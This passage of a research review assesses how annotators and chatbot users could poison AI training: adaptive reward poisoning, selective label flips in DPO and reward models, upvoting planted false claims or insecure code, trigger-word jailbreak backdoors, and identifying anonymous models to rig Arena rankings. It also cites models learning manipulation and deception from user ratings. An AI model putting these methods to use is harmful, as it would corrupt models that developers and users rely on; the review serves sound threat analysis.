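| Transformer trained against non-adaptive attacks | 40% | 88.1 ± 20.0 | 22.8 ± 1.6 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attacks | 10% | 21.5 ± 4.2 | 19.6 ± 3.8 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attacks | 20% | 26.6 ± 5.3 | 25.9 ± 5.1 |
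| Transformer trained against adaptive attacks | 40% | 37.1 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 6.4 |

Against Thompson sampling, the adaptive attacker did more than three times as much damage as the fixed rule when it could corrupt 10% of the rewards, but the difference at 40% is within the margin of error. A fixed rule that corrupts that many rewards may already do most of the possible harm. In the row of states, adapting helped when the attacker had more power, but that experiment varied the size of each change, while this one varied how often the attacker could make one. Each annotator usually supplies a small share of the labels, so the 10% results are closest to an annotator's position.

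The transformer trained only against non-adaptive attackers lost three to four times as much to adaptive attackers as to non-adaptive ones. After training against adaptive attackers, it lost about the same to both. This training may also worsen its performance when there is no attack. In the 40% setting, its regret without an attack was 21.3, compared with 13.8 for the other version, though the margins of error overlap.

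The adaptive attacker is more flexible as well as better informed, so some of the gap could come from its flexibility. It is a transformer and can choose a different change each time, while the non-adaptive attacker adds a constant to each of the five options. Both had 400 rounds of practice before the test.

### Hidden internals and hidden behaviour

An attacker who can't see inside the learner may still do nearly as well as one who can. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents a black-box attack called U2 against a long series of learners that take turns in the same environment. The attacker sees only the states the learners visit, the actions they take and the true rewards.

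With the first learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip. No action is then better than any other, and a competent learner has to try them all repeatedly to find that out. From these trials, the attacker learns where each action leads and what reward it would normally bring. The attacker therefore benefits from the same thoroughness that helps the learner learn well from honest rewards.

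Once these estimates are precise enough, the attacker stops exploring and calculates a fixed set of penalties for the remaining learners. The target actions keep their true rewards, and the penalties on the other actions are large enough to make the target policy optimal in every environment consistent with the data. The paper proves that the average cost per step can come close to that of a leading white-box attack. The cost of exploring becomes negligible when spread over enough later learners. An attacker who has already watched other learners behave normally may be able to skip the exploration.

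This doesn't contradict the exponential advantage of adaptive attacks. The white-box attack that U2 nearly matches is also non-adaptive in the 2020 paper's sense, because it uses fixed penalties that don't depend on what the learner currently knows. The two results also measure attacks differently, since a long delay at the start matters less and less in a long-run average. Finally, the proof assumes that the learner has some chance of visiting every state whatever policy it follows. In the row of five states, a learner that always goes right never reaches the left end, so the assumption excludes the problem that made steering valuable.

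U2 shows that an attacker can do without a learner's internals (its table, weights and algorithm) but needs to see its behaviour (its states and actions). The attacker uses the states and actions to make its estimates and later to decide which actions to penalise.

Even in the row-of-states example, hiding the learner's table alone would not protect it. The attacker knows the starting table and the update rule, and sees every move and reward, so it could calculate each update with simple arithmetic and keep an exact copy of the table without seeing the original. An attacker who doesn't know the update rule can still build an approximate copy. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) does this by repeatedly refitting a model to the victim's recent choices.

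An annotator can't keep such a copy, because they see only a tiny part of the data that changes the policy. They also have much less power over training than any of these attackers. In the row of states, the attacker can alter the reward at every step and choose the amount, and U2 begins by replacing every reward with a coin flip. Even the weakest attacker in the in-context tests could corrupt a tenth of all rewards, while one annotator among hundreds would usually supply a far smaller share of the labels.

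## Choosing a label after seeing the answers

An annotator who can't write prompts or answers can only choose between two labels for each pair, so they must decide which pairs to mislabel. They could flip labels at random, flip them on pairs about a certain topic or in a certain style, or look for the pairs whose labels would change the policy most. Information about the policy seems most likely to help with the last approach, which depends on what makes a pair influential.

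### How hard one label pulls

In direct preference optimization, the penalty for a pair is −log σ(m), where

m = β[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))].

The margin m is positive if, relative to the reference model, the policy has raised the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's, and negative in the opposite case.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so by the chain rule a pair moves the parameters at each step by

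step size × σ(−m) × ∇m,

where ∇m is the change in the parameters that would raise m fastest. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's gradient weight. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive it for any policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, which includes neural networks.

Suppose m = 2 under the honest label. The policy already favors the chosen answer, so the honest label has a weight of σ(−2), or about 0.12. If the annotator flips the label, the chosen and rejected answers swap and m becomes −2. The false label then has a weight of σ(2), or about 0.88, so it pushes the policy more than seven times as hard as the honest label would have, in the opposite direction.

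Knowing m would help an attacker mainly when the alternative to a false label is no label, as with a user who can rate a pair or ignore it. Such a user would have the most effect by mislabelling pairs the policy has already learned, where a false label pulls harder. But an annotator who submits a false label also withholds the honest one. At m = 2, the honest label would have pulled 0.12 towards the better answer and the false one pulls 0.88 away from it, a total change of 1. At m = 0, each pull is 0.5, and the total change is again 1. Because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, replacing an honest label with a false one shifts the gradient by β times a quantity that doesn't contain the gradient weight.

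An annotator, who sees only text, can't know m anyway.

In some training loops, even a white-box attacker would find nothing to exploit in m at the start of a round. If the developer resets the reference model to the current policy, π equals π_ref for every answer. Both logarithms and m are therefore zero for every pair, and every label, honest or false, starts with a weight of 0.5. The weights diverge after the first step, but by then the annotators have submitted their labels. If the developer keeps an older reference model, m differs between pairs from the start of the round.

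### What makes one flip bigger than another

Once the gradient weights are set aside, one flip differs from another only in ∇m. The length and direction of ∇m determine how far and which way a flip pushes the parameters.

Yang and colleagues study it in a simplified *log-linear* policy. A fixed program turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the policy learns how much weight to give each feature. Here ∇m is β times the difference between the two answers' features, and it stays the same throughout training. Flipping the label on a pair of near-identical answers has almost no effect, while flipping it on a pair with very different features has a large effect. Anyone who has the feature program can calculate the size of the effect from the text, without knowing the current policy. An annotator without the program could still make a rough estimate by judging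 how different the two answers are.

A full language model is harder to attack this way because its equivalent of the features changes during training, so the most influential pairs may change from one round to the next. Information about the policy would help, but the attacker would need the parameters themselves, and no annotator is known to have them.

The same algebra applies to a reward model, with the gap between the two answers' scores in place of m. The corrupted reward model is then used to train a policy, which may not pick up all of the damage. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotated data corrupted the reward model, but the attack needed a higher and probably impractical share to still work after reinforcement learning. The attack also needed a secret trigger in the prompts, so control of the labels alone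 was not enough.

### Flipping by what the text shows

Much of the earlier work on label flips chose pairs by properties that a reader could recognise. *RLHFPoison*, from 2024, presents RankPoison, a method for selecting flips that teach a model to write longer answers, which cost more to produce. The model's safety training remained intact, so a developer who tested only for harmful answers might not notice. RankPoison searches a dataset for its flips, but an annotator who wanted the same result could favour the longer answer, since length is obvious on the screen.

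An attacker can see the topic of a preference pair just as easily. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker is the platform on which a developer runs the training. The platform finds the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. It can find every relevant pair because it holds the whole dataset. An annotator could do the same to the pairs they were assigned, but honest annotators would label the other pairs on that topic correctly.

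*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of selection with a gradient-based one. The attacker wants to promote or demote a particular outcome, such as a certain answer, and can flip a limited number of labels. The gradient-based attack treats each flip as a continuous quantity and estimates how small changes in these quantities would affect the trained reward model. It improves the quantities step by step, then converts them back into whole flips. The simpler distance-based attack ranks the pairs by their similarity to the target outcome and flips the labels of the closest ones.

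In a test on safety data with LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for the attack to succeed nearly 100% of the time. The attack also substantially affected policies trained with the corrupted reward model. In the other tests, on simulated robots, Atari games and recommendations, many attacks came close to 100% success by flipping 1% to 10% of the labels. Neither method was best in every test, but the distance-based attacks were often competitive with the gradient-based ones and sometimes much better.

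Some versions of the distance-based attack measure similarity from the inputs alone, so hiding the policy being trained would not prevent them. A person could crudely imitate these attacks by flipping labels whenever an answer resembles the target.

In one setting, the attacker still knows every pair in the dataset. In another, it knows and can change only part of the dataset, but it can rank all the pairs in that part before flipping any.

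A single annotator is also less of a threat than the figure of 0.3% makes it seem. Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers each supplied about 4% of the data on average, more than ten times as much, but the 0.3% consists of the particular pairs the attacker most wanted. If a company assigned pairs at random, someone who received 4% of the dataset would get only about 4% of those pairs. They could flip the same number by mislabelling about one in every 13 of their own pairs, but most of those would resemble the target less closely.

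### Getting the same result with fewer flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (November 2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues make the attacker an annotator who can't alter the prompt or the answers. They call this arguably the most realistic threat and place three earlier studies in the same category: the one by Wu and colleagues, a 2024 study of preference poisoning by Pathmanathan and colleagues, and *RLHFPoison*.

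The method starts from an existing attack and looks for a smaller set of flips that would produce the same reward model. To see why one may exist, suppose a reward model has a single feature, the length of the answer. In each of three pairs, the better answer is 10 words longer than the worse one, and in a fourth pair it is 30 words longer. Flipping the fourth label has the same effect on the reward model as flipping the other three, so an attacker can make one flip instead of three.

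Real reward models have many more features, but a dataset usually contains far more pairs than that, so many different sets of flips have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues show that finding the smallest such set is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. This reduces the number of flips most when the model has few features relative to the number of pairs.

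The theory gives the attacker some unrealistic freedom. The attacker can set each label's probability to any value between 0 and 1, although a single label must favour one answer or the other. More importantly, the attacker has the complete labelled dataset. The calculation balances all the pairs against one another, so the right label for one pair can depend on thousands of others.

Yang and colleagues studied this problem in May 2026 for an attacker who wants to produce a specific log-linear policy. Each possible flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to a particular total. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. In practice, the attacker can use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the flip that best matches the shift still needed.

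The researchers tested this on real preference data by choosing some flips, calculating the total shift they would cause, and checking whether the method could recover the flips from that shift. In a test with 50 pairs and seven flips, the greedy method found all seven and no wrong ones in about 0.14 milliseconds. The policy trained on the recovered flips was about 19 times farther from the honestly trained policy than from the attacker's target. A solution always existed in these tests because the target shift was calculated from known flips, but a real attacker might want a policy that no set of flips can produce.

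The attacker again has the whole dataset, as well as the feature program. But some of the paper's limits hold however much the attacker knows. If the features of each answer form a vector of length at most 1, one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. An attacker who needs a total shift of G must therefore flip at least G/(2β) labels. With β = 1 and G = 1,000, that means at least 500 flips. A second limit on the shift grows with the square root of the number of flips, so it doubles when the number of flips quadruples. The number of labels each person controls therefore matters whatever that person knows.

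### Random and selective flips on the same data

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) gives the clearest measure of how much an attacker gains by selecting which labels to flip, because it compares three attackers on the same data. Yang, Xu and Lai trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, using 384 features from a small, freely available text encoder. Each attacker flipped 48,000 labels, or 30% of the total.

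The first attacker flipped labels at random. The second flipped the pairs with the largest effect on the gradient, whatever its direction. The third used the greedy method to aim for a target policy. This target was as far from the reference as the honestly trained policy was, but in the opposite direction.

The table shows how far each resulting policy was from one trained with ordinary DPO on honest labels. The researchers measured this distance as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, over lists of 100 possible answers to 5,000 new prompts. Zero means the policies are identical.

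| Choice of flips | Ordinary DPO | DPO corrected for random flips | DPO without the highest-impact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Largest effect | 0.155 | 0.304 | 0.018 |
| Aimed at a target policy | 0.289 | 1.079 | 0.335 |

With ordinary DPO, flipping the highest-impact pairs moved the policy nearly four times as far as random flipping did, and aiming at a target moved it seven times as far. These figures measure distance from the honest result, so a policy that moved farther doesn't necessarily give worse answers.

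Random flips do relatively little damage because they mostly cancel out. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, among similar pairs 70 labels pull one way for every 30 that pull the other. The net pull is 40% as strong as it would have been, but it is still in the right direction. A developer who knows the share of random flips can correct for this, and doing so cut the distance from 0.041 to 0.010. The same correction made the damage from the targeted attack almost four times worse, because targeted flips don't cancel out.

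Removing the 48,000 highest-impact pairs worked very well against the attacker who had flipped exactly those pairs. It failed against the targeted attacker because only 42% of the targeted flips were among them, compared with about 30% if that attacker had ignored impact. The direction of each flip evidently mattered a great deal, and an annotator would find that direction much harder to judge than the overall difference between two answers.

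Some of the selective attackers' advantage over random flipping comes from a limitation of the encoder. In 35,256 pairs, or 22% of the data, it gave both answers identical features, so flipping the label had no effect. The encoder reads at most 256 tokens of the prompt and answer together, and in many of these pairs a long prompt probably filled all 256. The random attacker therefore wasted about a fifth of its flips, while the selective attackers could avoid these pairs. A language model that read the full answers would not have this problem.

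The two selective attackers also needed different information. An attacker can find the pairs with the largest effect using only the answers and the encoder, without the honest labels or the current policy. To choose the target in this experiment, the attacker also needed to know what policy honest training would produce, which requires everyone's honest labels. Both attackers could search all 160,000 pairs, and both fixed their flips before training began. The sevenfold difference therefore shows the value of knowing the data, the features and the outcome of honest training, but not the value of watching the policy change.

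A share of 30% is also far more than one annotator is likely to control. Yang and colleagues call it a severe stress test, and they also tried the targeted attack with smaller shares on three datasets of 6,000 pairs each. The distance from the honest policy ranged from 0.071 to 0.120 with 30% of labels flipped, and from 0.010 to 0.015 with 5%. These numbers come from lists of only two answers, so they aren't comparable with the table. At 5%, the greedy method also fell short of the intended shift by more than two thirds. The smaller tests didn't include random flips, so they don't show whether targeting would still be seven times as effective.

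### Seeing one pair at a time

An annotator receives only some of the pairs, one after another, and can't return to earlier ones. How much these limits matter depends on the rule for choosing which labels to flip.

A rule based on topic or length works almost as well when the annotator can't see later pairs. The annotator can apply it to each pair separately because the right label for the attacker doesn't depend on the pairs that follow.

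In principle, an annotator could also apply a rule based on impact fairly well without seeing all the pairs first. Suppose an annotator will see 1,000 pairs and wants to flip the 300 with the largest effect. If they know roughly how the effects are distributed, they can set a threshold that 30% of pairs should exceed and flip every pair above it. By a standard calculation, this would usually give between 270 and 330 flips, and they would be nearly the same pairs as the top 300 in a full ranking. An annotator who didn't know the distribution could estimate it from the first hundred or so pairs. Measuring each effect is harder. Someone who reads two answers can tell whether they differ, but no study described here has tested whether human judgements of difference match the effect on a model.

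An annotator's limited view weakens the targeted attack most. Before choosing its first flip, the greedy method adds up the gradients of every pair in the dataset to calculate the total shift it needs. An annotator doesn't have the other annotators' pairs or labels, and some of those labels may not exist yet. With the feature program, they could keep track of the shifts from their own flips, but they wouldn't know how much more shift was needed or in which direction.

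An attacker working alone can also flip fewer labels. An annotator with 4% of a 160,000-pair dataset would label 6,400 pairs. Flipping 30% of them would give 1,920 false labels, or 1.2% of the dataset, compared with 48,000 in the experiment. To flip the highest-impact 30% across the whole dataset, the attacker would need nearly every annotator to cooperate, since those pairs would be spread among all of them.

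In one experiment, labels do arrive in sequence. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a program that learns to move around an 11-by-11 grid from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The program compares the moves it tries with a fixed reference move. An attacker intercepts each result before the program receives it. If the move fits the attacker's target policy, the attacker passes on the honest result. Otherwise, the attacker draws a false result as though the move had no value.

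The best policy was always to go right, but the attacked program learned to go down. The attacker had to interfere with a shrinking share of the program's moves, because the program gradually stopped trying the ones that the false results made look bad. The attacker didn't need a complete dataset or any knowledge of future comparisons.

The attack needed a great deal of control. The attacker could intercept every comparison, and its rule used the true reward of the reference move, which a human annotator would not know. The rule was also fixed in advance, so the attack was non-adaptive even though the data arrived over time. When the researchers tested a more robust learning method, the program chose the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as without an attack. However, the stated settings imply that the attacker in that test could flip fewer than one in a million comparisons for each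 move.

An annotator has less control than the attacker on the grid and less data than the attackers who searched 160,000 pairs. None of the results shows how much of the sevenfold advantage would remain for an annotator who had a small share of the pairs, saw each one once and judged them by reading. The offline studies also train on a single fixed set of labels, so they can't show whether seeing the next checkpoint's answers would help an annotator choose better flips in the following round.

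## Users who write the prompt and rate the answer

An attacker who uses a chatbot writes the prompt and can try to elicit a useful answer, while an annotator who gets pairs from a queue has to wait for a useful pair. The model still writes the answer, but the prompt affects which answers are likely. For example, a model that would almost never make a certain false claim in reply to an ordinary question may make it half the time if the prompt offers the claim as one of two possible replies.

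The simulated attackers who tampered with rewards had to first steer the learner to a rarely visited state, whereas a user can put a language model in an equivalent state with one message. The harder part is changing how the model answers other people, who will write ordinary prompts. The attack works only if what the model learns from the attacker's conversations carries over to theirs.

### Earlier attacks through prompts

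*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, assumes the attacker is an annotator who both writes the prompt and ranks the two answers, as Anthropic's annotators did in 2022. The attacker asks for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the data for the trigger to make the final model comply with all kinds of harmful requests. Poisoning 3% was enough when reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts, or when the attacker kept to a single topic.

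Rando and Tramèr took their prompts and answers from a dataset that Anthropic had published, so their simulated attacker never saw an answer from the model under attack and couldn't tailor prompts to it. They warn that the attack might behave differently when data is collected live. They also suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would stop a lone attacker. A chat product can't easily split the work this way when it collects votes, because the person who wrote the prompt is the one reading the answer.

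Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, study attackers who have no access to the labels either. These attackers are users whose prompts a company reuses in reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores the answers. They look for prompts that lead to toxic answers with wrongly high scores, and include a trigger word, such as a politician's name, in each prompt. Since they can't see the company's models, they search using GPT-2 in place of the chatbot and a public classifier of offensive language in place of the reward model.

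In the strongest result on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with 1% of the prompts poisoned, the average toxicity score was 0.254 when a prompt contained the trigger word and 0.078 when it didn't. The poisoned prompts were 40 of the 4,000 training prompts, about as many as the average user contributed to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. But the reward models in these tests were classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, so the result may not carry over to reward models trained on people's comparisons. The attack also depends on the substitutes making the same mistakes as the real models, which the attacker can't check before the company retrains.

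### Adding a vote

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this guesswork by reading the model's answer and voting on it, as any user can. This "unprivileged" attacker can write prompts and give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't edit an answer, see the weights or access anyone else's data. The company periodically trains the model on the collected votes. The attacker wants to make a false statement or an unsafe habit a likely response to a *target question* that other users will ask.

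A vote helps the attacker under three conditions. The prompt must be close to the target question, or the vote may change the model's answers only in unusual conversations like the attacker's. The model must have a real chance of giving the unwanted answer, because the attacker can't upvote an answer that never appears. And the model must not already be certain to give that answer, since training couldn't make it any more probable. Hilel and colleagues meet the last two conditions by getting the model to choose at random between the false answer and an ordinary one. The attacker then upvotes the false answer or downvotes the ordinary one, depending on which appears.

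A short calculation shows why an even chance suits the attacker best. Let p be the probability of the false answer under the attacker's prompt. The attacker gets to upvote it in a share p of attempts. KTO, the method for single labels that Hilel and colleagues mainly used, gives every upvoted answer the same weight at the start of training, and each upvote pushes up the model's internal score for the answer in proportion to 1 − p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

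p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. If there are only two possible answers, downvoting the ordinary one adds the same amount again.

Real models choose close enough to randomly for the attack. On a poster for the same work, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report that the false answer appeared 68% of the time with Zephyr-7B, 47% with Qwen 2.5 and 43% with GPT-5. At all three rates, p(1 − p) is at least 87% of its maximum. An attacker who wanted 200 upvoted false answers would need about 290 attempts with Zephyr and 465 with GPT-5. The researchers trained Zephyr on the votes, but not GPT-5, so the GPT-5 figure shows only that a commercial model can be led to give such answers.

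### What the votes changed

The basic experiment used 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users. After training Zephyr for one pass with KTO, Hilel and colleagues tested it on questions with two possible answers, one false and one ordinary. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the false answer the higher probability.

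They first measured an upper bound on the attack's success by letting a privileged attacker insert their own answers into the training data. The attack succeeded on 97% and 93% of questions in these tests. The tests used invented facts about imaginary animals, which the model can't have known beforehand. This is good evidence against a common view that preference training changes a model's style but not its knowledge. Users can't write the model's answers, however, so the result is poor evidence about what they could achieve.

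The results for ordinary users were much weaker. The table gives the multiple-choice results from KTO training. The attacker's prompt left out the target question in the first row and included it in the second.

| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's share of the data | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal, target question left out | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
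| Imaginary animal, target question included | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 of 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 of 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 of 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

Including the target question raised success by 14 percentage points, which supports the condition that the prompt should be close to that question. Even without the question, the model went from almost always rejecting the false statement to preferring it about half the time.

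The financial news consisted of four invented headlines about real subjects, such as an emergency interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve. Hilel and colleagues repeated the training 240 times for each combination of false and ordinary data. Five times as much ordinary data reduced the success rate by only 12 points, and they conclude that honest feedback does little to dilute the attack. Rando and Tramèr, who used a different attack and training method, had found that the attacker's share of the data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples.

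However, the ordinary data in the news experiment did little to counteract the attack. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, and Hilel and colleagues chose that dataset partly because it should barely change the model. The dataset also had nothing to do with the headlines. On a real service, other people would ask about the Federal Reserve, and some would upvote correct answers or downvote false ones. Nobody else would ask about an imaginary animal, so other users' votes would not counteract false claims about it.

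Multiple choice is also an easy test for the attacker, because the false statement is already among the options and the model only has to choose it. People usually ask open questions. For those, Hilel and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether the answer repeated the planted claim or showed its influence. With imaginary facts, the attack succeeded only 16% of the time, even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The poster reports 11% for an imaginary animal and 8% for false news, again with large amounts of data.

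Part of this drop may come from the training, because the two kinds of test used differently trained models. For the open questions, the researchers lowered the learning rate and made three passes over the data, since KTO could otherwise make the model collapse.

The attack worked far better with insecure code, succeeding on 60% of open requests. It trained Zephyr to write programs that switch off the check of a website's identity when connecting to it. Zephyr's earlier training data presumably included plenty of code that does this, so the attack only had to make a familiar choice more common, whereas it had to teach the facts about an imaginary animal from scratch. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred ratings are enough to shift a model's behaviour, but their multiple-choice test of insecure code used 2,000.

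The attack was also much weaker with DPO, where the success rates were 11% and 5%. *LLM Hypnosis* concludes in its revised abstract that the effects persist under both methods, so the vulnerability is not specific to one loss function. The figures support only a mild version of that claim. The DPO runs kept the KTO settings wherever training remained stable, so settings chosen for DPO might have helped the attacker more. The strong results so far apply to one 7-billion-parameter model and one training method.

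A developer could easily miss the change, because scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at about 60% throughout. In the privileged test they fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### What the attacker has to see

In each conversation, the attacker only needs to see whether the model gave the wanted answer, which is easy to recognise because the attacker supplied the wording. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's name or version, when the company will retrain it, or how other people vote. Annotators can't see the gradient weights, but this isn't a problem for the attacker, who uses the prompt to set how likely the wanted answer is.

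The attacker needs only a rough count to check the odds. If the wanted answer appears in 10 of 20 attempts, its true probability, p, lies between about 27% and 73% at the 95% confidence level. Even at the ends of that range, p(1 − p) is nearly 80% of its maximum. Counting works because the attacker's prompt narrows the possibilities to two, which an ordinary prompt wouldn't do.

The attacker votes on samples from the policy without knowing its weights. The attack is still non-adaptive, because the attacker can write the prompt and fix the voting rule on the first day and leave both unchanged as the model learns.

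In the experiment, a script, rather than an attacker at a chat window, combined stored prompts and answers into a simulated log and assigned the votes by rule. Zephyr and GPT-5 gave the false answer often enough that real conversations would plausibly produce a similar log. These rates don't show whether a company would then train on those votes, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial filters may already block the attack.

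### Beyond one round of training

*LLM Hypnosis* trained each model on its log only once, so it doesn't show an attacker responding to a new checkpoint. Such an attacker could ask the updated model the target question and use the answer to decide whether to continue. They might also have to change the prompt. If one round raised the probability of the false answer under the attacker's prompt from 0.5 to 0.9, each further attempt would have only about a third of its original effect. An attacker who kept counting how often the false answer appeared would notice this and could adjust the prompt to bring the probability back to about 0.5, while one who followed the original plan would lose most of the effect of their votes. Watching the policy change should therefore help an attacker, but no experiment has measured how much.

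Nobody appears to have published an independent replication either. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, describes a gradual form of the attack in which users keep eliciting biased answers and upvoting them until the model shifts. It presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment testing it.

The best evidence on repeated training comes from work without an attacker. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work through tasks by day, many of them in a simulated online shop, and retrained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study included 127 of these runs, some lasting a simulated year. In one group of five, the judge was a second small model that read the user's reactions and counted polite thanks after a failure as approval. Three of the five runs collapsed after training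 on such failures on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, final results tended to be worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81).

False approval can therefore do lasting damage when a model's later work depends on what it has just learned. But a planted lesson could also disappear, since Kongsilp's models trained each night on only the 150 most recent examples, and even correct lessons faded when new ones were scarce. If a company also relied mainly on recent feedback, an attacker might have to keep voting to maintain the effect. These models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and each learned from a single simulated user, who had far more influence than one hostile user among millions would.

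*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes a loop closer to the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, with simulated users, thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, and KTO. In each round, the researchers generated thousands of conversations and trained on the sixteenth with the best ratings and the sixteenth with the worst. Harmful behaviour emerged even though none of the simulated users was trying to plant it. A developer who found such behaviour in a real model would have trouble telling whether an attacker had caused it or the model had simply learned what gets good ratings.

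Some newer methods don't need a vote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on what the user writes next. The method compares the probability of each word in the model's answer with and without the user's follow-up message. If a user complains that an answer was too long, for example, the filler words become less probable once the complaint is taken into account, and training makes the model less likely to use them in future. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised the win rate of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

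This method would give a hostile user finer control than a thumbs-up does, because a thumbs-up applies to the whole answer, while a follow-up message can favour some words and count against others. The model would still need to have a real chance of writing the unwanted words, since the method weights each word by how likely the current model is to write it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and no published test has yet included a hostile user in the conversation.

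## Recognising which model wrote an answer

Companies don't usually tell annotators which model wrote an answer, but the wording can be enough to identify the model. The best measurements of this come from Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LM Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. Working out the names beforehand is called *de-anonymisation*.

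A dishonest Arena vote can move a model up or down the ranking, but unlike a dishonest training label, it doesn't change how the model answers. Arena uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, but it scores whole models instead of individual answers.

### Identifying a model by its vocabulary

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried this with questions such as "Who are you?" Some models gave their own name or their maker's almost every time, while others never did. Most gave only the name of their model family, such as Llama, which doesn't identify the version. Arena also discards votes on answers that name the model.

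Asking an unreleased model who made it can still reveal its maker. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) asked anonymous models on Arena this question and traced 64 private models to 10 companies. They could not identify another 14, which had code names such as "kiwi" and "pegasus".

Huang and colleagues had more success with ordinary answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to every prompt in a set of eight types, with 200 prompts per type. For each combination of prompt and target model, they trained a simple classifier to separate the target's answers from the other models', using only how often each word appeared. On English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models whose results the paper lists, where guessing would give 50%. Using only the number of words in each answer gave 67% to 78% accuracy. The models were easier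 to tell apart on maths problems, coding tasks and some prompts in other languages than in English conversation, and accuracy passed 95% with well-chosen prompts.

Each classifier works for only one prompt, so the attacker has to collect answers to that prompt from all the models in advance, then use the same prompt on Arena. The researchers estimate the cost at no more than about $2.20 per prompt.

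A later classifier by Sun and colleagues, described in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), needed no particular prompt. It was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five chat systems had written a text. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words, and 73.1% when the classifier used only formatting marks such as headings and bullet points. Most of the clues are evidently in a model's word choice and formatting.

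Some of these clues are large enough for a person to notice. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared six models from 2026 and found that contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. At those rates, a 100-word answer would usually contain no contractions from the lowest-ranking model and about three from the highest. The paper also found that style had shifted between the 2024 and 2026 models, so an attentive reader might be able to tell an old model from a new one.

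### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues ran simulations based on about 1.7 million real Arena votes to estimate what an attacker could do with such a classifier. Their attacker voted for a target model whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise left without voting. They assumed the classifier was right 95% of the time.

Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Low-ranked models had fewer existing votes to outweigh, so LLaMA-13B rose four places from the bottom of the list with 381. The attacker had to request far more comparisons than the number of votes needed, because Arena chooses which models appear in each one. With 129 models, each appears in about one comparison in 65, and moving Claude to first place took 206,000 comparisons.

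The attack still worked when the classifier sometimes misidentified the model. Lowering the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 90% meant that the number of votes needed to move LLaMA-13B up 50 places rose only from 1,246 to 1,383, and the number of comparisons rose from 80,000 to 100,000.

However, the simulations seem to leave out most false alarms. A classifier that wrongly attributes 5% of other models' answers to the target, and checks both answers in each comparison, would raise a false alarm in nearly 10% of the comparisons that don't include the target. Over 206,000 comparisons, this would add roughly 20,000 misplaced votes, about six for every correct identification. Yet the published total is 3,127 votes, which is close to the number of comparisons in which the target would appear. The extra votes would be spread over many models and might not change the ranking much, but they would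 make the attacker easier to notice. An annotator looking for one checkpoint's answers in a large mixed pool would have the same problem, because even a good classifier's detections are mostly false when the target is rare.

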